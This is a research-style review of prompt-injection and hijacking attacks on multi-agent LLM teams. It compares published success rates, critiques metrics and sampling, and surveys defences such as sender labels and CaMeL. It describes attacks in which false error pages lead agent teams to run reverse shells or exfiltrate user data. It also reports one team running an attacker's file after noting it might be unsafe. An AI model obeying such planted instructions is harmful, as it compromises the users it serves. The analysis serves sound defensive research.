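Suppose a team accepts a false message when it acts as if the message were true, and completes the attack when it carries out every step the attacker needs. Then

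$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{accept}) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{accept})$$

Take a rainfall page whose false error tells the team to download and run a program. With an older model, the team accepts the error in 80% of runs and completes the attack in 40% of those. With a newer model, it accepts in only 60% but completes the attack in 90% of those. The success rates are

$$0.8 \times 0.4 = 32\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$$

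The newer model accepts the page's claims less often, but its user is worse off because completion grows by a factor of 2.25 while acceptance shrinks by a factor of only 1.33. The same happens whenever completion grows by a larger factor than acceptance shrinks.

The length of the attack matters too. If a model gets each step right with probability $s$, independently of the others, it completes $k$ steps with probability $s^k$. Suppose $s$ is 80% for the older model and 95% for the newer one, with the same acceptance rates as before:

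| Steps in the attack | Success, older model | Success, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 57% |
| 2 | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 33% | 49% |
| 8 | 13% | 40% |

So if this account is right, capable models should look safer against short attacks and more dangerous against long ones.

A model can't complete more than 100% of the attacks it accepts, which limits how much harm extra skill can do. If it already completes 90% of them, more skill can make it at most 11% more useful to the attacker, whereas its acceptance rate could in principle fall to zero. For a given attack, acceptance should therefore matter more as models improve. But attackers could respond by asking for longer and more ambitious tasks.

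None of the main experiments reports acceptance and completion rates separately. But the success rate is the product of the two, so neither can be lower than it. If an attack succeeds in 97% of runs, the team must have accepted the message in at least 97% of them.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini

In the false-error experiment by Triedman and colleagues, GPT-4o was far more vulnerable than GPT-4o mini to one version of the attack and far less vulnerable to another. Under Magentic-One, the local file succeeded in 97% of runs with GPT-4o and 35% with GPT-4o mini. The web redirect, which makes the team download such a file first, succeeded in 58% and 88%. The other two AutoGen teams show the same reversal. These are the averages over all three teams, with models from 2024:

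| Model | Local file | Web redirect | Single web page | Screenshot of the redirect page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 65% | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 95% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 80% | 21% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 44% | 2% | 3% |

GPT-4o averages 55% and GPT-4o mini 54% across all four kinds of input, so a developer who looked only at these averages would conclude that the choice between the two models makes no difference.

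The minimum rates help to explain the reversal. Under Magentic-One, GPT-4o mini must have completed at least 88% of the redirect attacks it accepted, and the last stage of the redirect is running a file like the local one. It could evidently do that. If it completed the local attack equally often, it accepted the local file's false error in at most

$$\frac{0.35}{0.88} \approx 40\%$$

of runs, whereas GPT-4o accepted it in at least 97%. For the redirect, the same reasoning gives GPT-4o an acceptance rate of at most 66%, if it completes attacks at least as reliably as the smaller model, and GPT-4o mini at least 88%.

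On these figures, GPT-4o, the more capable model, was easier to deceive with the file but harder to deceive with the redirect, which was the longer attack. The account of steps predicts the opposite.

The file and redirect columns in the paper appear to be swapped, which makes the results hard to interpret. If the per-model rates are mislabelled, and not the averages, GPT-4o's 97% is for the longer attack, and the results fit the prediction well.

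One remark in the paper supports the per-model labels as printed. Triedman and colleagues say that Magentic-One with Gemini 1.5 Pro ran the attack marginally more often than it managed to read a harmless web page. It read the harmless page in 86% of runs, so the remark fits the printed redirect rate of 88% but not 97%. This is weak support, because the researchers may have based the remark on a mislabelled table. The reversal between the two GPT models is real under either reading, but its cause is uncertain.

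### Giving up easily

The Gemini results are more consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash in all twelve comparisons, which cover four kinds of input in three AutoGen teams. The control experiments suggest that Flash's advantage doesn't come from better judgement. When the researchers asked outright for malicious code to be run, neither model ever refused, and Flash ran it in 41% of cases and Pro in 37%.

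Flash could also do the basic work, reading a harmless local file in 96% of runs, compared with 100% for Pro. So a team running on Flash could open files and run a harmful program without objecting, yet the attack using the malicious file succeeded in only 8% of its runs.

The most likely explanation is that Flash's team stopped when it hit the false error, perhaps telling the user that the file wouldn't open. A more capable model tries to get past an error, which makes it useful but is also the behavior the attacker relies on. In the formula, Flash would then have a low acceptance rate even though it wasn't suspicious. The published rates can't confirm this, but it would explain why a weaker model can seem safer without being more careful.

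A team can also recognise a danger and still go ahead. In one CrewAI run, the team reasoned that running the attacker's file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a dummy file to practise on and read that, but found that it wasn't what the user had asked for, so it went back to the attacker's file and ran it.

### Different models for the orchestrator and its colleagues

Agents in a team can run on different models. Triedman and colleagues tested all four pairings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in CrewAI, with one model for the orchestrator and one for the sub-agents (the other agents in the team). They tried both a reverse shell and data theft, in which the team builds a profile of the user, downloads a script and sends the profile to the attacker.

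| Orchestrator | Sub-agents | Shell, local file | Theft, local file | Shell, web | Theft, web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 68% | 37% | 62% | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 70% | 65% | 30% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 30% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 48% | 42% | 43% | 3% | 34% |

The orchestrator's model made more difference than the sub-agents' model. With the sub-agents held constant, attacks succeeded more often against a GPT-4o orchestrator than a GPT-4o mini one in seven of eight comparisons, with average success rates of 47% and 28%. Changing the sub-agents from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o lowered the average only from 40% to 35%.

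The researchers suggest that more advanced orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably. If so, a better orchestrator should make more difference to data theft, which takes more steps than opening a shell. It barely does. For the reverse shell, the average is 57.5% with the GPT-4o orchestrator and 34.5% with GPT-4o mini. For data theft, it is 36.75% and 21.5%. The ratios are

$$\frac{57.5}{34.5} \approx 1.67 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{36.75}{21.5} \approx 1.71$$

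The higher rates with the GPT-4o orchestrator may therefore come from something early in both attacks, such as the decision to fix the error at all. The comparison rests on only four averages, too few to confirm this, and Triedman and colleagues don't report how well each pairing does ordinary work.

A more capable orchestrator may also have no way to detect the attack, because the file agent can report a false error in the same words as a real one. Better judgement should be most useful in the agent that opened the file, because that agent has the evidence.

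The pairings partly support this idea. Stronger sub-agents lowered the average from 34% to 22% under the GPT-4o mini orchestrator, but made almost no difference under GPT-4o. Perhaps GPT-4o keeps trying until it gets around a careful sub-agent, while GPT-4o mini gives up. Choosing a cheap orchestrator on the basis of this table would be risky, though, because the team might be safer only by doing less.

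### Closed and open models in TAMAS

Of the ten models in the TAMAS benchmark, none newer than 2025, five are closed, which means that customers can use them only through the developer's service, and five are open for anyone to download. Kavathekar and colleagues found that the closed models were better at resisting orders planted in a tool's output, with a success rate of 15.6% in Magentic-One compared with 39.2% for the open ones. The gap for false claims of authority was smaller:

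| Attack | Arrangement | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order planted in a tool's output | Magentic-One | 16% | 39% |
| | Round-Robin | 38% | 75% |
| | Swarm | 42% | 61% |
| False claim of authority | Magentic-One | 74% | 82% |
| | Round-Robin | 70% | 90% |
| | Swarm | 76% | 88% |

Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that attacks in the user's prompt work about equally well on both groups. The 20-point gap in Round-Robin, which seems to contradict this, comes mostly from the two Gemini models refusing many requests. The three GPT models carried out 85% of the false-authority requests in Round-Robin and 92% in Swarm, so they were hardly safer than the open models.

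A perceptive model can notice that a planted order has nothing to do with the user's task. When a false claim of authority is in the user's own prompt, the model has little reason for suspicion except that the request is harmful.

Closed models aren't necessarily more capable, however. The closed group includes two small, cheap models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the open group includes two with 32 billion parameters. It is fairer to compare larger and smaller models from the same family, and TAMAS has three such pairs: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. Averaged over the three AutoGen arrangements, the planted orders succeeded 34% of the time with the larger models and 39% with the smaller ones. Most of that difference comes from one pair in the Swarm arrangement, where GPT-4o followed 38% of the orders and GPT-4o mini followed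 68%.

The larger siblings did worse against false authority, carrying out 80% of the requests compared with 73% for the smaller ones. Again, this difference is largely due to one pair. In Magentic-One, Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out 90% of the requests and Flash-Lite carried out 44%, though Flash-Lite tried and failed at most of the rest. The gap between the closed and open groups must therefore have more to do with how the developers trained their models than with size.

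### Resistance or failure?

A low attack success rate in TAMAS could mean that the team resisted the planted order or that it wasn't capable enough to carry it out. The grades don't separate the two, because a team that ignores the order apparently gets the same grade as one that tries to obey and fails. GPT-4o, the judge, can grade an unsuccessful attack only as a refusal, a delayed refusal or a failed attempt, and its instructions don't specify whether "the task" is the user's or the attacker's.

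Kavathekar and colleagues also combine their safety score with the share of needed tools that a team calls in ordinary tasks, using a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. With $S$ for safety and $U$ for that share, the combined score is

$$\frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

This penalises teams that are safe only because they do nothing. It can't correct the grading, so it still undervalues a team that ignores bad orders and continues its job. With that limitation, GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4o mini in three of the five arrangements and lower in the other two.

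The figures for ordinary tasks do help with interpreting individual models. These are results for planted orders in Magentic-One:

| Model | Carried out the order | Attempted and failed, or ignored it | Refused, at once or later | Needed tools called in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 90% | 2% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 36% | 54% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 4% | 88% | 8% | 21% |
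| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 42% | 8% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 58% | 42% | 0% | 28% |

GPT-4o and Flash-Lite have similar rates in the first three columns, but probably for different reasons. The planted orders arrive in tool output, so a team that rarely uses its tools may never read them. GPT-4o called most of the tools that ordinary tasks needed, so it would have seen most of the orders and could have obeyed them. Flash-Lite called about a fifth of the tools needed.

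Incompetence doesn't reliably protect a team, though. DeepSeek-R1-32B called only 28% of the needed tools in ordinary work but carried out 58% of the planted orders. Even a weak team can follow a planted order because it names one tool and the agent that has it, whereas an ordinary task takes four or five steps and several agents.

Because the attack is so short, completion should be high for almost any model that reads the order, and most of the difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek should come from acceptance. The account of steps predicts that a better model will help against this kind of attack, and GPT-4o's 8% is the best evidence from these experiments that a better model sometimes helps.

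### Commands from a fellow agent

The harmful-command experiment is also a short attack, since the agent needs only to decode a program and run it. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, sent each of 18 models six versions of the command from a user, a document and a peer agent. Their results include four pairs of siblings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: GPT-4o and its mini version, GPT-4.1 and its mini version, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Adding up the prompts that worked gives:

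| Source of the command | Larger siblings | Smaller siblings |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 13 of 24 (54%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| A document | 7 of 24 (29%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| A peer agent | 19 of 24 (79%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |

The larger models were clearly more careful with commands from users and documents, but that advantage almost disappeared when the command came from a fellow agent. The exact sizes of the gaps aren't reliable, because each cell had only 24 trials and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for most of the gap on documents. The direction makes sense, however, because a peer passes on only the bare command, which gives a perceptive model fewer warning signs to recognise.

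The results may also overstate how well the larger models resist hijacking. Lupinacci and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that work across models without customisation, and an attacker who knew which model a team used could tailor prompts to it.

### When one of the agents is malicious

On ACIARENA, the benchmark with one compromised agent, more capable models had no advantage. An and colleagues compared three models from 2024, which they rank from largest to smallest as GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Hijacking, disruption and exfiltration attacks all had their lowest average success rates against GPT-4o mini.

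They add that stronger models did worse when the attacker's goal was disruption. This can't be a steady trend across the three models if GPT-4o mini had the lowest rate, because Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model, then had a higher one. The claim holds for GPT-4o against GPT-4o mini. That single comparison supports the researchers' more cautious conclusion that capability doesn't guarantee robustness.

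TAMAS includes a similar attack, in which one agent gives false or useless output. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4o mini in Magentic-One (38% versus 20%) and Round-Robin (48% versus 26%), but less so in Swarm (28% versus 38%). This loosely fits ACIARENA's result, but suggests that the way the agents are arranged can reverse it.

A plausible explanation is that more capable models are better at completing the attack. When An and colleagues ran an automated search for effective attacks, the best ones tended to demand an exact output format or include persuasive instructions for later agents. A model that follows detailed instructions well will reproduce this text more faithfully. A weaker model may drop a required line, and the attack then fails the benchmark's string search even if every agent believed the message.

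The comparison is also complicated because the compromised agent in these tests normally runs on the same model as the other agents, so upgrading the team upgrades the compromised agent too. GPT-4o may be no easier to deceive than GPT-4o mini, but better at deceiving other copies of itself. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the compromised agent's model fixed and change only the others. The false error in a file doesn't have this problem, since its text is the same whichever model reads it.

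### Models from 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of the Cornell Tech, TAMAS or ACIARENA attacks on 2026 models, either in independent research or in developers' system cards. An and colleagues say that query costs kept them from testing even GPT-5 and Gemini 3. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether a current model would run the attacker's file in 97% of runs or in 5%.

Other kinds of experiments give some indication. Attackers in the Gray Swan contest beat every model at least some of the time, but the contest tested only single agents, not teams.

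Choi and colleagues tested forged data on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their results suggest that newer models are better at rejecting orders from the wrong source than at noticing false information. The false error relies on false information, so progress against ordinary prompt injection may not do much to stop it. The later attacks by Jha, Triedman and colleagues also suggest this, since they got past defences even when advanced models did the checking.

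The study of ideas that spread between agents comes closest to comparing 2026 models in a team. The idea that AI should dominate humans didn't take hold with the OpenAI and Anthropic models, including the smaller of the two Claude models, so size alone doesn't explain which models resisted. As in TAMAS, the developer seems to matter more. But a model trained to reject an ideology may still believe a fake error message.

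In the Check Point experiment, the result depended so heavily on what the teammates did that a single figure for how easily a model can be misled would mean very little.

Repeating the simplest Cornell Tech attack would take only 60 runs for each combination of model and team. A rerun could also record, in each run, whether the orchestrator assigned the file to the code agent, as a measure of acceptance, and whether the program then ran, as a measure of completion. Triedman and colleagues kept full logs, so they could probably make the same count for the 2024 models without running anything again.

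## Why success rates from different studies cannot be set side by side

The Cornell Tech study and TAMAS both tested what they call indirect prompt injection, in which orders are hidden in outside content, on the Magentic-One and Round-Robin arrangements. The attack almost never worked against AutoGen teams in the Cornell Tech study, but in TAMAS it worked 27% of the time in Magentic-One and 56% of the time in Round-Robin.

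Triedman and colleagues took their orders from earlier research, as a baseline for the false error. Kavathekar and colleagues planted theirs in the output of tools. The choice of models explains part of the gap, because TAMAS includes open models that readily obey planted orders. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, appear in both studies:

| Arrangement | Cornell Tech baseline | TAMAS, all ten models | TAMAS, GPT-4o | TAMAS, GPT-4o mini |
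|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 0% | 27% | 8% | 16% |
| Round-Robin | 1% | 56% | 50% | 54% |

With the two shared models, the gap shrinks to about 12 points in Magentic-One but stays at about 50 in Round-Robin, so something besides the choice of models must differ.

Success rates may differ partly because the studies require different harmful acts. In the Cornell Tech study, the orders have to get a team to run malicious code, typically a short reverse shell in plain Python that Triedman and colleagues describe as unambiguously unsafe. In TAMAS, the order only has to get an agent to call a tool that the researchers have already given it. For example, the news team's distribution agent has a tool for boosting emotionally manipulative articles, which needs no input, so a single call completes the attack.

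The ordinary tasks differ too. In the Cornell Tech study, a team of agents opens one file or page. A TAMAS task takes several steps and two or three agents, which call tools throughout, so an extra call stands out less. The scoring also differs because the tools do. The Cornell Tech study counts runs in which the program would have executed, while TAMAS counts calls to the harmful tool.

These differences are enough to make both results believable, though nobody has varied them one at a time to find out which matters most. Studies of "indirect injection" can differ in how persuasive the injected text is and how much the team has to do.

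### What counts as success

| Study | A run counts as a success when |
|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues | The team would have run the attacker's program |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | The program runs and connects to the attacker's machine |
| Kavathekar and colleagues, planted orders | The log contains a call to the harmful tool |
| An and colleagues, hijacking | The final response contains a particular string |
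| An and colleagues, disruption | GPT-4o decides that the attack disrupted the task |
| Arif and colleagues | The compromised agent's output contains a marker |

ACIARENA can count an attack as successful when nobody runs the program, and miss one when the program runs before the team gives a clean answer. The Cornell Tech rule counts the second case but not the first.

The rule for counting an attack as successful can greatly change the success rate, even within one experiment. In TAMAS, the collusion attack with GPT-4o in Round-Robin has a success rate of 6% if both agents must complete their parts and 48% if one is enough.

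With Llama-3.1-8B, both agents reportedly succeeded in 34% of Round-Robin runs, but at least one used its harmful tool in only 20%. That is impossible if both figures describe the same runs and count success the same way. GPT-4o judged the first figure, while the second counts tool calls, so the judge may have counted attacks that the agents never carried out. The 34% may also be a misprint, because the text of the paper says both agents succeeded in 2% to 16% of runs.

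Judge models grade some questions more accurately than others. When Kavathekar and colleagues compared their automated grades with human labels, the F1 score was 100% for planted orders but 75% for agents that contradict each other. Triedman and colleagues tried to classify their logs with GPT-4o mini, but it missed too many cases, so they used text searches and manual checks instead. Small programming choices can also affect results. An and colleagues print a disruption attack whose program records a success if the judge's reply leaves out the verdict.

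Studies even differ on when an attack meant to spoil a team's work counts as successful. When a compromised agent gives false output, TAMAS counts the attack as successful if the team produces something misleading or fails its task. In ACIARENA, AgentVerse answered 54% of medical questions correctly during disruption attacks, but GPT-4o found disruption in only 18% of runs. Counting every wrong answer as a success would have raised the rate to at least 46%, but that would include questions the team gets wrong without an attack.

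### Runs or models

Lupinacci and colleagues report that 100% of models ran a harmful command for a peer agent, but each of the six prompts had up to three runs, and one success in those 18 was enough. If each run succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, a model that gets all 18 runs counts as vulnerable with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^{18}$$

That is 60% when $q$ is 5%, and 85% when $q$ is 10%. A model that resists nine attempts in ten will therefore probably still be counted as vulnerable.

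Recounting some of the Cornell Tech results by model shows how far apart the two units can be:

| False-error attack | Average over runs | Models that fell at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Local file, Magentic-One | 58% | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Local file, Round-Robin | 58% | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Single web page, Selector | 22% | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Single web page, Magentic-One | 22% | 3 of 4 (75%) |

In the first row, Gemini 1.5 Flash counts as fallen because of two runs out of 60.

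Converting in the other direction is harder. In the peer experiment, 81% of the combinations of model and prompt worked. If a combination counts as working when any of three runs succeeds, the success rate for a single run could be as low as

$$1 - (1 - 0.81)^{1/3} \approx 43\%$$

This lower figure applies if every combination is equally likely to succeed. If each combination either always works or never does, the rate for a single run is 81%, the same as the rate for combinations.

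Both units are valid. Counting models helps someone who wants to know whether any model is safe against an attacker with several attempts, while an administrator estimating the damage from one malicious email needs the rate per run.

### The attacker's starting point

Most published rates assume that the attacker has already reached the team. The Cornell Tech user asks the team to open the malicious file or page. Lupinacci and colleagues kept the whole malicious instruction in one passage of a document, together with ordinary content, so that the agent would be more likely to retrieve it. The risk to a user also depends on how often this happens:

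$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{exposure})$$

Suppose a team encounters a malicious file in one task out of 1,000, and the attack succeeds 97% of the time. The user then suffers about one hijacking per 1,000 tasks. A corrupted agent that is present in every task and succeeds only 10% of the time causes about 100 hijackings over the same number of tasks.

TAMAS counts a run as a failed attack even if no agent reads the planted order, so its success rate combines how often agents read the order with how often they then obey it. Kavathekar and colleagues also let the attacker add harmful tools to an agent, which is more access than the word "indirect" suggests. Those tools could stand in for ones that a real agent would already have, but then the result applies only to teams that have such dangerous tools.

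A single rate can also combine several kinds of attacker. ACIARENA's hijacking rate for a team pools attacks through an agent's input, its profile and its messages. The attack by Arif and colleagues requires control over both the user's prompt and one agent's hidden instructions, and its success rate includes the chance that the two halves of the attack never meet. Comparing that rate with the Cornell Tech rate would compare an attacker who has access at two points with an outsider who only has to publish a page.

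### Fixed and adapted attacks

An attack written for one team is usually stronger than a general-purpose one. After building their general-purpose attacks, An and colleagues searched further for attacks on teams with the researchers' own defence switched on. Hijacking rates rose from 7% to 37% for AutoGen, from 3% to 13% for AgentVerse and from 0% to 10% for MetaGPT.

All these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 runs per team. If the further search had made no difference, a rise as large as AutoGen's, from two successes to eleven, would occur about once in 100 such comparisons. AgentVerse and MetaGPT each rose by only three successes, which could easily be chance. The NIST test of single agents found a much larger increase.

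Instructions can also vary within a study that seems to use one attack throughout. The Cornell Tech "web redirect" makes AutoGen and MetaGPT teams download a file containing a false error and view it, while CrewAI teams download the executable file itself and run it. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 62% of runs in CrewAI and 58% in Magentic-One, but the two systems received different instructions. In a CrewAI run that Triedman and colleagues print, the malicious file even names the team's code agent and its tool.

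A success rate measured with optimised attacks may overstate the danger from an attacker who copies an old template without testing it.

### Ordinary work, measured three ways

CAMEL's low hijacking rates in ACIARENA look much less impressive beside its failure at most ordinary tasks. A reader needs that second number for every team, but "benign utility" doesn't mean the same thing in each study:

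- Triedman and colleagues check whether a team can report the contents of a harmless file or page.
- Kavathekar and colleagues calculate the share of necessary tools that a team calls in 100 harmless tasks.
- An and colleagues check whether the team's answer to a problem is correct.

The same team could score 100% on reading a file and 20% on solving a problem, so subtracting one study's utility from another's would be meaningless.

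Used within a study, even a simple check can rule out an explanation. MetaGPT's Data Interpreter ran the malicious local file in only 8% of runs with GPT-4o, and it might have been unable to open files at all. Triedman and colleagues give the rate for harmless files only as an average over the systems, which is 99% for GPT-4o. If the five systems count equally and the other four never failed, MetaGPT still read the file in at least

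$$5 \times 99\% - 4 \times 100\% = 95\%$$

of runs. Its low attack rate therefore has some other cause.

Lupinacci and colleagues instead record whether the user receives a correct answer in a run with a poisoned document, which is closer to measuring stealth than usefulness.

### Three systems called AutoGen

AutoGen is a library, and "an attack on AutoGen" can mean an attack on almost any team that someone builds with it. Three of the studies use the name for quite different systems:

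| Study | The agents | How they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues | A file agent, a web agent, a coder and a program that runs code | Magentic-One, Selector or Round-Robin |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | Four specialists in a field such as law, with simulated tools | Magentic-One, Round-Robin or Swarm |
| An and colleagues | An assistant and a user proxy | A conversation of at most three turns |

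An appendix of the ACIARENA paper describes the two-agent version. This version follows the settings of MASLab, a shared codebase for agent teams, and limits each model reply to 1,024 tokens. The conversation ends after three turns, so the team has little chance to replan repeatedly, which may have helped the false error succeed in Magentic-One.

Success rates of 97%, 8% and 81% are all accurate for attacks on AutoGen, but each comes from a different test. The 97% is for the false error in a file, and the 8% is for planted orders in TAMAS. Both attacks were on Magentic-One teams using GPT-4o, but those teams have little in common beyond an orchestrator. The 81% is for hijacking ACIARENA's pair of agents on programming tasks with GPT-4o mini.

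### The choice of tasks

Keeping the team and model fixed still leaves a large range. With GPT-4o mini, hijacking ACIARENA's AutoGen pair succeeded 19% of the time in mathematics, 47% in medicine, 50% in science and 81% in programming. The overall figure then depends on how many tasks come from each field. If 70% were programming tasks and each of the other fields supplied 10%, the rate would be

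$$0.7 \times 81\% + 0.1 \times (19\% + 50\% + 47\%) \approx 68\%$$

With 70% mathematics instead, it would be 31%. Neither mix is unreasonable, and the team's security is the same in both.

An and colleagues suggest that programming is vulnerable because code is long, complex and executable, so harmful lines are easy to insert and hard to notice. The attacks may also differ between fields, and part of the gap in success rates between fields could come from their wording. For example, one of the exfiltration attacks printed in the paper is an instruction to include the user's access key in a code comment, which makes no sense for a medical question.

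The paper also has no single rate for programming. Hijacking of the AutoGen pair succeeds 81% of the time in the main results, but 93% in the undefended row of the comparison of defences. Exfiltration is higher in the main results, at 78%, than in the comparison, at 54%. A different backbone model could explain these differences, but the table of defences doesn't list one.

### Sampling error

Some differences are too small to interpret even when the studies match. For a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent runs, an approximate 95% interval is

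$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50%, the 60 runs behind each Cornell Tech rate give

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.13$$

or ±13 points. The 50 cases behind each TAMAS rate give ±14. Narrowing the margin to ±5 would take about 384 runs.

The margin of error for a difference between two rates is wider than the margin for either rate alone. In the web-redirect attack on GPT-4o, the success rate was 58% in Magentic-One and 73% in Round-Robin. That 15-point gap has a margin of about ±17 points, so it could be due to chance. In the local-file attack in Magentic-One, the rate was 97% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-4o mini, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

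The formula doesn't work at 0% or 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. If an attack fails in all $n$ trials, a common alternative is to use $3/n$ as the upper limit on its success rate. After 60 failures, the true rate could still be about 5%, which matters if an attacker can send thousands of emails.

Runs that repeat the same text aren't independent samples of what attackers might write. If all ten repeats of each Cornell Tech combination had the same outcome, the researchers would in effect have six observations, and the margin of error near 50% would be about ±40 points. The real margin is probably between ±13 and ±40 points, but narrowing it down would require the results for each combination.

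Kavathekar and colleagues publish intervals that try to account for differences between their five domains. They resample the results 10,000 times, and the effect on the margins goes both ways:

| Result in Magentic-One | Success rate | Simple formula | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 44% | 30–58% | 19–69% |
| One agent gives false output, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 36–64% | 42–58% |

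The wide interval probably means Flash-Lite behaved very differently across domains. The narrow interval is less reliable, because five domains can give similar results by chance.

Arif and colleagues say they ran 50 episodes for each configuration, so their rates should come in steps of 2%. But all nine of their rates before optimisation are multiples of 10%, which would be very unlikely with 50 episodes and is what ten would produce. At a rate of 40%, the margin of error is ±14 points with 50 episodes and ±30 with ten. If they ran only ten, the differences they found between stars, chains and other network shapes are even weaker evidence than they appear.

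### Averages that do not match

The apparently swapped AutoGen averages in the first version of the Cornell Tech paper are easy to check. The Round-Robin results for the redirect are 73%, 100%, 73% and 60%, which gives

$$\frac{73 + 100 + 73 + 60}{4} = 76.5$$

The average printed at the end of that row is 58%. The same check for every system and for both attacks gives:

| System | Redirect, printed | Redirect, recalculated | File, printed | File, recalculated |
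|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 58% | 67% | 67% | 58% |
| Selector | 64% | 70% | 70% | 64% |
| Round-Robin | 58% | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 49% | 3% | 2% |

Exchanging the columns repairs all six AutoGen averages. It doesn't repair MetaGPT's, which are off by a few points for some other reason.

The error also affects the paper's introduction, where Triedman and colleagues say that a malicious web page succeeds 45–64% of the time, averaged across models. Averaging the per-model rates gives 49–77%. Someone who quotes the introduction would therefore understate how often the web attack succeeds, unless it is the per-model rates that are mislabeled.

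A reader who takes an average from a later version should recalculate it and name the version. Revisions can change a headline figure for other reasons too. For example, the later version of the study by Lupinacci and colleagues added prompts, which changed its headline figure.

### What a comparable report would state

A percentage needs a good deal of company before anyone can compare it with another. The local-file attack on GPT-4o in Magentic-One shows what that would look like:

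| What to state | The Cornell Tech file attack |
|---|---|
| Backbone model and its date | GPT-4o, 2024 |
| The agents, their tools and who chooses the next speaker | A file agent, a web agent, a coder and a program that runs code, under Magentic-One's orchestrator |
| What the attacker controls, and how the team comes to read it | The contents of one file, which the user asks the team to open |
| The ordinary task | Reporting what is in the file |
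| Whether the attack was fitted to the target | Three prepared wordings of the false error |
| The success rule and who applies it | The attacker's program would have run; a modified code runner records this |
| Successes and attempts, with the number of distinct texts | About 58 of 60 runs, from three errors and two requests, ten times each |
| Ordinary work by the same team and model | Harmless files read in at least 95% of runs, worked out from an average over systems |
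| The same request without the disguise | Not isolated; the older templates differ in more than the disguise |
| Version of the paper | The first |

Publishing the full logs would help even more than a longer table, because another researcher could then apply a different success rule to the same runs.

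## Defences and what they cost

A defence can act at several points between the rainfall page and the moment the attacker's program runs. It can label messages to show where their text came from, filter them before the next agent reads them, or restrict what the agents can do afterwards. Most defences also make the team worse at ordinary work, sometimes by enough to explain the whole drop in successful attacks.

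### Labels that name the sender

Lee and Tiwari tested a simple defence against their self-copying instruction, using OpenAI models from 2024 and earlier. The framework labels each reply with the sending agent's name, so the next model can distinguish a fellow agent's words from the user's. On its own, this lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. An instruction copied from a web page still arrives under the web agent's name, which is accurate but doesn't show where the instruction came from. A model can also correctly identify a text as an email and still follow the instructions in it.

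Another label, a special symbol that marks text from other agents, at first stopped every attack, but after Lee and Tiwari revised the attack to neutralise the symbol, 76% of attacks got through. Combining the symbol with the sender's name brought the rate back to 0%. Combining the name with a rule never to alter the user's instructions let 3% through, and combining it with a repeat of the user's request let 16% through.

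These combinations look strong, but the attacks were handwritten, and one revision had already turned a perfect defence into a poor one. Lee and Tiwari acknowledge that automatically generated attacks might get past the labels. They give no figures for how well the agents do ordinary work with the labels in place.

Delimiters, which wrap outside text in fixed markers, stopped hardly any attacks in the same test. Random markers are harder to imitate, and they gave partial protection in Choi and colleagues' experiments on forged data.

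### Provenance that travels with the data

A stronger kind of label stays attached to a piece of data wherever it goes, and a program enforces it. CaMeL, a 2025 design for single agents, works this way:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but nothing from outside, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program, stores each tool's result in a variable, and tracks which variables depend on outside data.
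3. If a step requires reading the data, such as writing a summary, a second model does it. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.

The planning model never receives the rainfall page. The page can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. This property is called control-flow integrity.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a team can lose this property even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. In their demonstration on GPT-5.2, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator's program puts the summary, which includes the planted instruction, into the sentence it sends to a notification agent. That agent's planning model reads the whole sentence as its user's request,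 so it plans both the Slack message and the email. The database agent and the orchestrator both follow their plans exactly.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents where one agent's tool returns untrusted data. If that agent has a subordinate, some request will lead it to put the tool's result in the subordinate's instructions. Otherwise, it has a superior, which can ask for the result and then use it in a second instruction to the same agent. The proof assumes only that agents can make ordinary requests like these.

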